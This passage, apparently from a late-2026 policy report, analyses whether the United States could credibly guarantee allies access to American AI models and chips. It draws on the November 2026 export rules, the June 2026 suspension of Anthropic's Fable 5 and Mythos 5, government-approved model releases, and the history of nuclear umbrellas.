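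Taiwan has committed to $250 billion of private investment in American chip and AI production, and another $250 billion in government credit guarantees to support further investment. It made these commitments without getting a seat in the coalition or a promise of access to American models.

| Partner | Tier in the Diffusion Framework | Pax Silica summit, December 2025 | San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 |
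|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Top | Signed | Signed |
| South Korea | Top | Signed | Signed |
| Netherlands | Top | Attended without signing | Did not sign |
| Taiwan | Top | Did not sign; separate statement in January 2026 | Did not sign |

The two partners that have not signed the new declaration are home to TSMC and ASML, the companies whose cooperation would be most important for an output cap to work.

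### New chip licences for a partner

Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on Sunday 15 November. By Monday, the Commerce Department had released a rule requiring American export licences for advanced chips going to Singapore.

The administration had considered a broader rule. In March 2026, news reports described a draft that would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, with heavier conditions for larger purchases and a demand for investment in the United States. An ally would have had to invest to get permission to buy, with no guarantee of later deliveries. The November rule has no worldwide licence requirement based on destination. It names five countries where BIS sees a higher risk that chips will end up in China: Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The secretary of commerce can add others after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national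 security adviser, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

A second part of the rule covers data centres everywhere, including in the four chip-producing partners. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the computing power they cannot import. Chips now need a licence to go to any data centre that gives companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries access to more than 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 H100s.

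The new rule also affects allies that already have their chips. An operator that starts renting chips to a restricted customer needs American permission, even if it imported them earlier for another purpose. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer. The rule gives American officials a say in who uses an ally's machines, but it does not let them switch the machines off.

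The rule's legal basis is uncertain. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its export rules, and it had supported a bill to give it power over remote access. Congress has not passed the bill. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) therefore questions whether BIS has authority for all parts of the rule. It also quotes BIS's statement that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, and interprets this as a sign of division within the government. If the government is divided, an ally seeking guaranteed access would need to know which part of it could give that guarantee.

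Singapore responded by offering to cooperate. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said the government would try to ensure that legitimate businesses kept "trusted access" to AI infrastructure, according to CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate American checks on how companies use their chips. He distinguished the chips that Singapore uses from those that only appear in its sales records, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue but used only 1 percent of the chips, according to figures from 2025.

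Washington had a reason to act, since US officials had accused Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, of sending Nvidia chips on to China, and the company was still under investigation in Singapore. A serious access guarantee would need to allow for such cases, because no American government would promise to keep supplying chips that were reaching China. But Singapore had no agreed procedure to rely on, such as a notice period, a chance to answer the evidence, or a rule that restrictions should fall on the suspected company before the country.

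Shipments began stalling at once while buyers and suppliers worked out what documents they needed, according to The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*. Nvidia and other suppliers reportedly paused or reduced deliveries, although the Singapore government said those reports were unconfirmed.

In *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*, Chen sees the rule as evidence that Washington will increasingly act alone to protect its interests in advanced chips, even at its partners' expense. He expects Congress to go further. The proposed AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block chip exports, so an ally might lose a delivery even after the administration had approved it. The MATCH Act would press partners to align their controls on chipmaking equipment with America's or face unilateral American controls on their companies. This would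 most directly affect the Netherlands and Japan.

### Sovereign on American technology?

Two administration officials describe an ally's digital sovereignty in opposite ways. Helberg has argued that it is a trap, while Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presents it as something America can export. When applications for the exports programme opened, the Department of Commerce quoted Kratsios on "sharing a trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world".

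Kratsios's offer would let a country run American systems at home without first building its own. The administration has added initiatives to support this, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Opens Next Phase of AI Export Program, Invites Industry Proposals*. They include partnerships with leading companies in allied countries, American technical experts sent abroad, and money from US agencies and a World Bank-backed fund. Kratsios has described such efforts as critical to keeping Chinese chips and AI from gaining global influence.

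For many countries this may be a good deal. A government that mainly wants to keep its hospitals' data under national law can largely do so with American hardware in a local data centre, if it holds the encryption keys. But it would still need Washington's consent for replacement chips and new models, so it would have less sovereignty than the term usually implies. In the same statement, Kratsios said the programme would cement America's position as the "indispensable engine" of AI for its partners.

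Helberg treats the pursuit of digital independence as a mistake, which is closer to what allies would have to accept under an access guarantee. The declarations he has led offer shared protection and diversified supply chains instead. Israel, a founding member of Pax Silica, calls its version "Collaborative Sovereignty". Erez Askal, who heads Israel's National AI Directorate, says in Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* that countries build technological sovereignty through deep alliances and not in isolation. This argument makes sense for chips, but it is weaker for relying on another country's models when the alliance sets no terms for using them. Chavez has proposed written assurances to fill this gap.

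Taiwan has a commercial reason to resist Helberg's view. James Huang, the chairman of its trade promotion council, said in September 2026 that every country was trying to build its own sovereign AI and that Taiwan would be happy to help (*Pax Silica could boost Taiwan-Philippines tech ties, Taiwan trade chief says*, 2026). He also praised Pax Silica as a very important alliance. He saw no conflict between joining an American-led coalition and selling other countries the hardware for national AI.

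Singapore shows the practical limits of Kratsios's offer. Its telecoms company Singtel rents out Nvidia chips through RE:AI, which it describes as "a sovereign AI platform that serves Singapore only". Most of the customers are public bodies or research agencies. Four of the platform's six megawatts were already in place when the November rule came out, so Singtel expected little immediate effect, but it said it would work with the Singapore government to obtain the necessary American licences. A competitor headquartered in the United States could avoid the licence requirement by reporting its shipments, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs could give American data centre operators an edge*. Under the rule, it is therefore easier to put chips in Singapore if an American company owns them.

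## What did the suspension of June 2026 show?

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, from using Anthropic's two newest models. The ban lasted 18 days. It was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. No promise of access was in force, so the case shows how Washington treats allies' access without one.

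### Allied access before the order

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026. The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic kept it off general sale. Instead, the company gave about 50 organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme whose members use the model to find and repair flaws in widely used software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that members found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months.

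Allied governments wanted the model too, since attackers might soon have something similar. At first only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, could evaluate it, and European Union institutions openly demanded access (Stanciuc, 2026, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*).

On 2 June, Anthropic opened the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, health care and communications. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. Anthropic declined to name the organisations, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Free Press Journal lists Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, France, Germany and India among the countries. Around the same time, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered access to the EU, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s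 latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Anthropic had worked with the US government on the expansion, but the company made the offers. The government had not promised any of these organisations that their access would last.

Also on 2 June, the White House published an executive order that invited developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before release. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a paper from the British defence research institute RUSI, points out that the government would see these models before any other "trusted partner", and that a classified threshold would determine which models counted. An ally therefore couldn't know in advance which models it would have to wait for.

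### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released a newer model in two versions on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on sale to the public worldwide. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners received it.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, which Anthropic considered minor. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the letter followed about 24 hours of urgent contacts between companies and officials.

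The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to obtain an individual licence before exporting the Mythos or Fable models to any destination or providing them to any foreign person, wherever that person was (News Times 2026, reprinting a Bloomberg report). It did not explain why the restriction was necessary. It also threatened criminal charges, according to a PYMNTS headline, *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

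The order relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under American export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". The letter therefore covered a hospital in London, a Canadian engineer working in California and Anthropic's foreign employees.

A business guide from Digital Applied (2026) identifies the letter as an "is informed" notice, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a specified item. The government can send such a notice without first publishing a regulation. The Diffusion Framework gave companies about four months to prepare, but this order took effect immediately.

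The order's legality was doubtful. Rasser cites a Harvard Law Review analysis observing that when a foreigner queries a model on American servers, the software never leaves the country. WilmerHale notes that the Commerce Department had earlier given a similar reason for leaving rented computing power outside its export rules. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's legal powers. SC Magazine UK reports that developers on the company's team in Canada had lost access.

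### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The US order did not require a general shutdown (CADE Project, *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*).

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Many people reach a model through another company's product, and the developer may not know who is using it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned its clients that they might have to control every internal tool or automated agent that passed requests to a restricted model.

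The shutdown was wider than the order, which may have helped the allies. American companies had lost the models too, so they had their own reasons to press for a quick solution. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, it could have kept serving Americans inside the United States, and the government would have faced less pressure from them. SC Magazine UK reports that Fable 5 came back after Anthropic introduced nationality checks, but Anthropic's post about the return doesn't mention them. If developers do adopt such checks, a future order could cut off foreigners without affecting Americans at home.

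### What the allies lost

The Next Web reports that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers in Britain had built Fable 5 into their work and lost access to it without warning. Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said the ban had direct implications for defence. The British government reportedly asked for an exemption and did not get one.

The immediate damage was probably limited. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few organisations had probably come to depend on it. Anthropic kept its other models running, including Claude Opus 4.8, and customers could switch to those or to a competitor. But even a close intelligence partner of the United States could not get an exception.

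The EU lost its access to Mythos days after Anthropic offered it. The order also covered foreign organisations using Mythos 5 to defend their networks, but Anthropic's American customers lost the model at the same time.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release. The order applied to AISI's foreign staff as it did to other foreigners, but AISI's reported exclusion from testing came later and had a different cause. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic did not give AISI Mythos 5.1 to test before its launch on 1 September, although similar American organisations did get it. It was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model.

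Anthropic had not explained the decision when ITPro published its article. British officials worried about a wider protectionist trend among American technology companies. Only a week earlier, however, OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before release. If Anthropic made the decision itself, a promise from Washington not to block access would not have helped AISI.

### How access returned

On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to a second letter. Foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic could use the model too. Everyone else still needed a licence, and the restrictions on Fable 5 remained. Chatham House notes that all the approved organisations were American.

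Lutnick also kept the right to alter the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Four days later the department lifted the controls on both models. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. These included giving the government expanded early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, sharing information about misuse, and providing computing power for government research.

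| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | On sale worldwide | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for all customers | Off for all customers |
| 26 June | Still off | Approved American organisations |
| 1 July | On sale worldwide again | Approved American organisations; talks continuing on other partners |

Foreign customers regained access to Fable 5 at the same time as Americans. Approved American organisations were the first to regain access to Mythos 5, the more sensitive version, and at the end of June Anthropic was still working with the government to expand access to other American and foreign partners.

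### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

News came on 25 June that, while the order was still in force, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners approved by the government. One was the Office of Science and Technology Policy under Kratsios, who advocates exporting "sovereign" American AI. This was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

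The next day, OpenAI released the model's three versions as a preview for about 20 companies, which the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that officials were approving access customer by customer, Quartz (2026) reports. In a milder public statement, OpenAI said that it had told the government which companies were taking part and that the arrangement was voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). The company expected to make the model generally available within weeks.

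This kind of delay could weaken an access guarantee without breaking it. If the guarantee covered only models already on sale, Washington could still ask a company to hold back its next model from an ally. The ally would face a wait of uncertain length but couldn't complain that it had lost a service.

In July, CNBC reported that organisations now needed the government's approval to take part in Project Glasswing or Daybreak, a similar programme at OpenAI. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the report and links the change to a government programme called Gold Eagle. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

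By September, companies were eager to join the "trusted partner" programme, which gives members advanced models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* calls membership one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America" and describes uncertainty over how it works. A foreign government trying to get its national bank or power company onto such a list needs to know the criteria and whom to ask.

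### The position in December 2026

The June licence requirement is gone, but the Commerce Department can withdraw access again when it thinks fit, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* pointed out in July.

The chip rule that took effect on 19 November removed the Diffusion Framework's unenforced control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). But it does not set general terms for foreigners' use of models hosted in the United States.

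An ally's access to ordinary commercial models therefore depends mainly on the developer's own terms, unless Washington intervenes. Access to the most capable cyber models also appears to depend on government approval. Removing the control on weights may not make it easier to give an ally its own copy, because a government that believes it can restrict a hosted model by letter would presumably claim the same power over a transfer of weights, where its legal case is stronger.

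### Security, leverage or error?

The timing suggests that the suspension was a domestic security measure and wasn't aimed at allies. Officials heard of a specific problem and acted within about a day. The order treated allies and adversaries alike, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The government lifted it in return for commitments from Anthropic, with no reported concession from any ally. The first restrictions on GPT-5.6 also kept the model from most Americans.

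A quarrel between the administration and Anthropic may also have contributed. In March, the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk after Anthropic sought limits on the use of its models. A senior Pentagon official called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "a liar". Rasser says an outside observer could reasonably suspect personal animosity, though his criticism of the process does not depend on it. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a "fragile truce" between the company and the administration. If the quarrel did influence the order, allies lost access partly because of a dispute they had no part in.

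Others saw the suspension as a demonstration of leverage. Axios describes the restrictions as part of a transactional approach to alliances, in which partners matter for how they can help the United States win the AI race. Trump told Axios that "we are leading everybody by a lot" and criticised Europe's lack of enterprise. Britain's failure to get an exemption and the American-only list of 26 June both fit this view. The treatment of the EU and several European governments also fits, since they joined Pax Silica in late June while Washington was still restricting their access to frontier models.

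But leverage normally comes with a demand, and none is known here. According to RUSI, European leaders did not discuss the directive when they met Trump and the heads of AI companies at the G7 summit in June. Chatham House reports that there were attempts at the summit to negotiate an access scheme for "trusted partners", so governments were already thinking about the terms of access.

The order may still have given Washington unplanned leverage. On 1 July the European Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the EU wanted more talks with Anthropic about Mythos, and added that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". His remark suggests that Brussels expected American officials to raise the EU's AI rules in a wider technology dialogue then being prepared.

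Anthropic preferred to call the suspension an error. On the first evening, it said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it believed there had been "a misunderstanding". The quick reversal supports this interpretation, as does the return of Fable 5 to all countries at the same time. Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that the model's safeguards were extremely strong, though it has an obvious interest in saying so.

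The government's later conduct makes it hard to believe that the suspension was only a mistake. Officials reserved the power to repeat it, asked OpenAI for similar restraint and started approving partner lists, which they would have had little reason to do if they had simply made an error. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress" and did not admit that the original order had been wrong.

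Security concerns best explain the order itself, but when officials decided who should get Mythos 5 back, they put American organisations first. That may have been a cautious first step rather than a way to press allies, but the effect on an ally waiting for the model would have been the same. Chatham House criticised the policy's volatility more than any fixed aim behind it, and volatility alone is a problem for a country considering giving up its own AI programme.

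### Speed, notice, consultation and appeal

The June suspension confirmed how quickly users can lose access to a hosted model. Anthropic announced the shutdown the same day it received the letter. Restoring Fable 5 took more than two weeks, even though American companies wanted it back, so an ally should plan for an interruption of weeks.

Customers got no notice. The government's letter took effect on receipt, although it could have set a short deadline to let hospitals or network defenders finish urgent work. The affected users had done nothing to cause the restriction. O'Keefe's proposal had left open how a recipient could be sure that the supplier would switch off a model only after a breach, and in June the supplier's government switched one off without a breach.

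Washington consulted its allies after the decision, if at all. The reported contacts before the letter involved American companies and officials, and Britain had to ask for an exemption afterwards. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should be included in the process so that controls would be "synchronized" rather than imposed. Less than five months later, Washington's chip rule introduced a new licence requirement for the Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities, Holland & Knight reports.

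Appeals were open mainly to companies. Anthropic could apply for a licence or negotiate with the Commerce Department, and Legion could go to court as a customer. An allied government had no procedure of its own. It could lobby Washington or encourage a company to challenge the order, but no neutral body would hear its case or require the department to show its evidence.

Governments and researchers drew different conclusions from the suspension. RUSI expected a stronger push for national models, and a coalition of British companies had announced plans for one. A University of Surrey paper recommended that Britain negotiate access guarantees between governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments would work with American systems where they could and "build around what we can't".

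The case cannot show that an access guarantee would fail, because Washington broke no promise to its allies in June. A formal commitment might have led officials to warn London first or to exempt British users, and breaking it would have damaged diplomatic relations. The commitment might also have made no difference to officials who had about 24 hours and believed national security was at stake.

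The June suspension was also easier on allies than a similar order would be under an output cap. They could still use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models, and could buy chips to run open-weight models at home. The EU, for example, had access to OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it waited for Mythos. An ally that had given up its own programme under a cap would have fewer alternatives, and most of them would be American too.

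## How far does the comparison with a nuclear umbrella hold?

An ally that accepted guaranteed access to American AI and computing power would depend on the United States for something it might otherwise have built itself. Many allies already depend on the United States for nuclear protection, and some of them gave up the chance to build their own bomb. Their experience is the closest available evidence on whether such an arrangement can last. But nuclear weapons and AI differ in ways that affect how far an ally can trust the guarantee.

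### What a nuclear guarantee promises

A nuclear state deters attacks on itself by threatening to retaliate. In extended deterrence, it also threatens a nuclear response to attacks on an ally. The promise usually rests on a defence treaty, such as the one that created NATO in 1949. Narang (2014), in *When Nuclear Umbrellas Work*, distinguishes two effects. The adversary should be afraid to attack, and the ally should feel safe enough not to build the bomb.

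The promise is easy to believe while the adversary cannot hit the protector's cities. By 1961 the Soviet Union could hit American cities, and the French president, Charles de Gaulle, raised the problem with John F. Kennedy in Paris. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1961), de Gaulle said that NATO dated from when the Americans had a practical monopoly of nuclear weapons. Now that each side could destroy the other, he expected the United States to use its weapons only if it believed its territory was directly threatened. Narang describes the familiar doubt about whether the United States would risk New York to save London or Paris.

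Kennedy replied that losing Europe would mean certain defeat for the United States, and that American troops were there partly so that any Soviet attack would automatically be an attack on America too. De Gaulle answered, "Since you say so, Mr. President, I believe you," but still asked how anyone could be certain. He thought that in Kennedy's place he would not know when he would use the weapons. When Kennedy pointed out that France would have the same trouble convincing the Germans that French bombs protected them, de Gaulle answered that the Rhine is much narrower than the Atlantic.

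A more credible guarantee would not have fully satisfied de Gaulle. He believed that the French would not obey a state that had handed their defence to someone else, so he wanted a national defence even though he considered American nuclear power essential. Some arguments for sovereign AI are similar. A government that wants its own models for reasons of law, language or national standing will still want them even if the American supply is perfectly reliable.

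### How a promise becomes believable

The economist Thomas Schelling worked on this problem from the 1950s. If the Soviet Union attacked an ally, an American president would have to choose between abandoning the ally and inviting the destruction of his own country, and he might well abandon the ally. Schelling's solution was to change the choice in advance, so that backing down became impossible or very costly. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, examines five methods that Schelling described:

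- letting a crisis become dangerous enough to escalate by accident
- signing an alliance treaty or making a public promise
- stationing a small force abroad, whose deaths would push the government to respond
- appearing irrational enough to carry out a suicidal threat
- making the response automatic

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways leaders can make a promise credible. A leader ties hands by creating a penalty that applies only if the leader later backs down, such as the anger of voters. A leader sinks costs by paying in advance, for example by mobilising troops.

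As a simplified version, suppose the protector values the ally's safety at *v* and will lose *c* if it later keeps its promise. With no signal, it keeps the promise if *v* > *c*. A penalty *a* for backing down changes the condition to *v* + *a* > *c*, so the protector will keep some promises it would otherwise have broken. A sunk cost is lost whether or not the protector keeps its promise, so the condition is still *v* > *c*. It helps only as evidence that the protector values the ally, because a state that cared little would not have spent the money.

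In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, though this makes war more likely. Fearon acknowledged that the logic against bluffing doesn't hold in every real case, and left this as a puzzle.

Reiter argues that governments rarely tie their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. He finds that every alliance since 1945 has flexible wording that lets a member stay out of a war without clearly violating the treaty. He thinks governments prefer to sink costs, since money already spent does not limit what they can do later. But his argument covers only commitments to go to war, and he expects governments to bind themselves more readily where flexibility matters less.

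The June suspension suggests that Washington would not make a firmer commitment to allies on AI than on defense, even though serving an ally's hospitals does not put American cities at risk. Officials eased the suspension but kept the power to repeat it. A written access guarantee would probably include a security exception, which could cover many of the cases that worry allies most.

A treaty with flexible wording can still be useful. Fuhrmann and Sechser's *Signaling Alliance Commitments* (2014) used data on nuclear weapons stationed abroad between 1950 and 2000 to compare the deterrent effect of those weapons with that of formal alliances. Formal alliances with nuclear states appeared to deter attacks. Stationing weapons on the ally's soil did little by comparison, according to their summary, *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*.

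A public promise may therefore have some force without expensive equipment to back it up. But the location of AI systems matters more than the location of warheads, because an American warhead in West Germany officially stayed under American control, while an ally with its own chips could run a copy of a model's weights without asking anyone.

### Do guarantees keep allies from building the bomb?

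For an ally deciding whether to give up a national AI programme, the more relevant question is whether nuclear guarantees persuaded other states to go without the bomb. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Bleek and Lorber combined a statistical comparison across many countries with a case study of South Korea from the late 1960s to the mid-1980s. They concluded that guarantees significantly reduce recipients' tendency to seek nuclear weapons. According to Narang, they found this effect at all three stages they examined: exploring the idea, pursuing a weapon and acquiring one.

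Earlier statistical work gave weaker support to the idea that nuclear guarantees prevent proliferation. Narang cites two studies, by Singh and Way and by Jo and Gartzke, in which states with a nuclear ally were less likely to acquire the bomb but not significantly less likely to pursue it. In two others, by Fuhrmann and by Müller and Schmidt, states with a guarantee were more likely to start a programme or acquire a weapon. The studies covered different countries and periods and used different methods. Narang notes that the estimated effect on proliferation is generally negative but often too uncertain to distinguish from zero. He concludes that guarantees work on average but have failed in several important cases.

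Narang analysed defence pacts between 1950 and 2001 to find out why some guarantees fail. Allies with more precise treaties and more closely linked military institutions spent less on defence and were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. He argues that detailed terms are hard to negotiate and carry out, so agreeing to them shows that the protector is serious. If the same is true of AI, a text that named models, volumes and notice periods would reassure an ally more than the general language of the San Francisco Declaration.

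Reiter's earlier *Security Commitments and Nuclear Proliferation* (2014) explains why a threatened state might refuse some kinds of protection. A commitment, such as foreign nuclear weapons on the state's territory, reduces its fear that the protector will abandon it in a war, but may increase its fear of entrapment, where the protector drags it into a war it wants to avoid. An ally offered American AI might have a milder fear of entrapment if Washington expected support against China in return.

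All this evidence has a selection problem, because governments do not give guarantees at random. The United States tends to protect states that face serious threats, and those states also have the strongest reasons to want the bomb. Simply comparing states with and without guarantees would therefore make guarantees look less effective than they are. But Washington may give its firmest guarantees to governments it already expects not to seek the bomb, which would bias the comparison the other way. Statistical controls help only with differences that researchers can measure, and a government's private intentions are hard to measure.

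Cause and effect may also run the other way. Phillips argues in *Securing guarantees* that nuclear programmes can strengthen great powers' commitments. An ally that starts work on a bomb may get a better guarantee as a result, and the data would then show a strong guarantee alongside a weapons programme.

Fearon's *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994) identified a related problem in the study of deterrence. Challengers choose which commitments to test and tend to avoid the obviously firm ones, so crises are a biased sample for judging how well deterrence works.

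Researchers disagree about which allies sought the bomb. Narang lists Taiwan and South Korea among those that did not pursue nuclear weapons. But Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, cites a count by the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy in which 12 of 27 states under American protection explored or pursued them during the Cold War, including Taiwan and South Korea. Many datasets leave out West Germany. With so few cases, a handful of decisions about which countries to include and how to classify them could change a study's result.

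### West Germany: a guarantee with a threat attached

Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, argues that the United States had to threaten West Germany with abandonment, as well as reassure it, to keep it from seeking the bomb between 1954 and 1969. In his theory, an insecure ally wants its own weapons however strong the guarantee looks, because it can never be sure how a future government in Washington will behave. The protector therefore has to threaten to leave if the ally pursues them and promise to stay if it stops. The threat works best on an ally that depends heavily on its protector.

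Miller judges that West Germany had perhaps the strongest commitment the United States has ever given. It had a treaty, and it hosted hundreds of thousands of American soldiers, as well as American nuclear weapons that its own troops could physically access under a NATO plan. West Germany was still interested in the bomb. This is a difficult case for the theory in Monteiro and Debs (2014). *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* argues that only very powerful states, and weak ones without ironclad guarantees, decide that they need the bomb. Miller thinks Gerzhoy explains West Germany's interest better.

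In September 1962, Kennedy privately told the British defence minister that if West Germany began a weapons programme, the United States would have to reconsider keeping forces in Europe and might even have to "haul out". The remark comes from declassified documents in the Wilson Center's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty and the German Nuclear Question*. Kennedy also backed a Multilateral Force, a proposed allied nuclear force with West German participation, partly to make the West Germans less likely to demand their own weapons. Miller notes that when President Lyndon Johnson dropped the plan, West Germany began to consider nuclear weapons again. American protection may not have been enough to satisfy West Germany without a share in control of nuclear weapons.

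How much the threat prevented is debatable. In July 1962 the American embassy in Bonn saw no West German intention to start a nuclear weapons programme, though it thought some leaders kept the possibility at the back of their minds. American intelligence reached a similar view in June 1963. West Germany may have cared more about keeping the option of a bomb than about having one.

Domestic politics mattered too. Kurt Kiesinger, the conservative chancellor until 1969, never approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the National Security Archive. His successor, Willy Brandt, had supported it, and West Germany signed within weeks of his taking office. Bonn joined the treaty on condition that the American guarantee continued, as described by Payne (2026), in *German Nuclear Independence from Washington?*

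Alexander Lanoszka studied West Germany, Japan and South Korea for his book *Atomic Assurance*. According to HCSS's *Paul van Hooft contributes to H-Diplo roundtable on Alexander Lanoszka's Atomic Assurance*, he argues that American coercion mattered less than people assume, and that an ally's economic or technological dependence does more to stop a nuclear programme. An ally under an output cap would be dependent in this way from the start. If it could not buy enough chips for a frontier model, Washington would have little need to threaten it.

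The protector would then find it harder to assure an ally than to threaten it. Gerzhoy's bargain works only if the protector can withdraw its protection, but a protector that can cut off an ally for restarting its AI programme can also cut it off for other reasons. Miller adds that Gerzhoy does not make clear how many troops, or how much consultation, an ally needs to feel secure, and nobody has answered the equivalent question for AI either.

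### A rare crisis and a daily service

No American president has had to use nuclear weapons to defend an ally. The long peace in Europe is weak evidence that one would have, since the Soviet Union may never have planned to attack. An AI company, by contrast, provides access every day, so an ally can count the interruptions. A few years of uninterrupted service would be direct evidence of American reliability, so in ordinary times the AI promise can become more credible than the nuclear one. It would be weaker evidence of what the United States would do in an emergency. Before June 2026, for example, no ban on a particular model had given Anthropic's foreign customers reason to expect one.

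The AI promise is also much easier for the United States to keep. Supplying a model to a British hospital does not expose San Francisco to attack, so de Gaulle's main reason for doubt disappears. In the simplified version of Fearon's argument, *c* is small, at least while chips are plentiful. But the penalty for breaking the promise is small too. A president who abandoned an ally to invasion would damage every other American alliance, whereas suspending a model for two weeks would mostly cause annoyance. Occasions to break the promise would also be far more frequent, for example during a trade dispute or after a new security report.

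An AI guarantee is weaker than a nuclear one against small acts of coercion, because AI access is delivered daily and can be restricted a little at a time. Kennedy could threaten to withdraw troops, but he couldn't suspend part of the nuclear guarantee for two weeks. An American official who wants a concession on AI rules could delay an approval, reduce an ally's allowance or hold back the newest model. The ally would be unlikely to break with Washington over any one of these, so its threat to retaliate would not be very credible.

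Doubt also weakens an AI guarantee more than a nuclear one. Even a modest chance of nuclear retaliation may deter an attacker, and the ally is then safe whether or not the president would really have acted. But a hospital that relies on an American model benefits only if the model actually responds when it is needed.

### Shared warheads and single-use chip-hours

The same American arsenal can protect Norway and Japan at once, and it does not shrink when another country joins NATO. But other parts of the guarantee must be divided among allies. A soldier stationed in Germany cannot also be in South Korea, and de Gaulle worried that crises in Asia, Africa or Latin America would compete with Europe.

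Allies compete for AI access all the time, because an hour on a chip that serves a Dutch ministry cannot serve anyone else. Model weights are more like a nuclear arsenal in that the same weights can serve many allies, since a developer can copy them at almost no cost. But each new ally still needs its own chip-hours, which would be harder to find under an output cap.

Allies may also be slower to object when one of them is cut off. Schelling thought that a network of alliances made each promise more credible, because failing one ally would alarm the rest. But if Washington cut off one country's AI during a chip shortage, the others might get the spare capacity, so some would have less reason to complain even though they could be next.

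### Presidents and companies

The American government owns its nuclear weapons, and the president decides whether to use them, but private companies own the leading AI models. A promise of AI access from Washington would depend on firms that could raise prices, retire a model or go bankrupt. The promise is less credible unless it also binds those companies.

On the other hand, the companies want foreign customers. Kwon, who wrote of an "AI umbrella", warns that restrictions could reduce American AI firms' revenue and growth. In Fearon's terms, the firms are a domestic audience that could punish a president for breaking the promise. But their influence has limits. Kwon cites Nvidia, which could not fully exploit the Chinese market because of export controls. Washington kept those controls despite Nvidia's lost sales. The companies would probably find it easier to defend sales to an ally, as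 long as officials did not see a security threat.

### What a breach looks like

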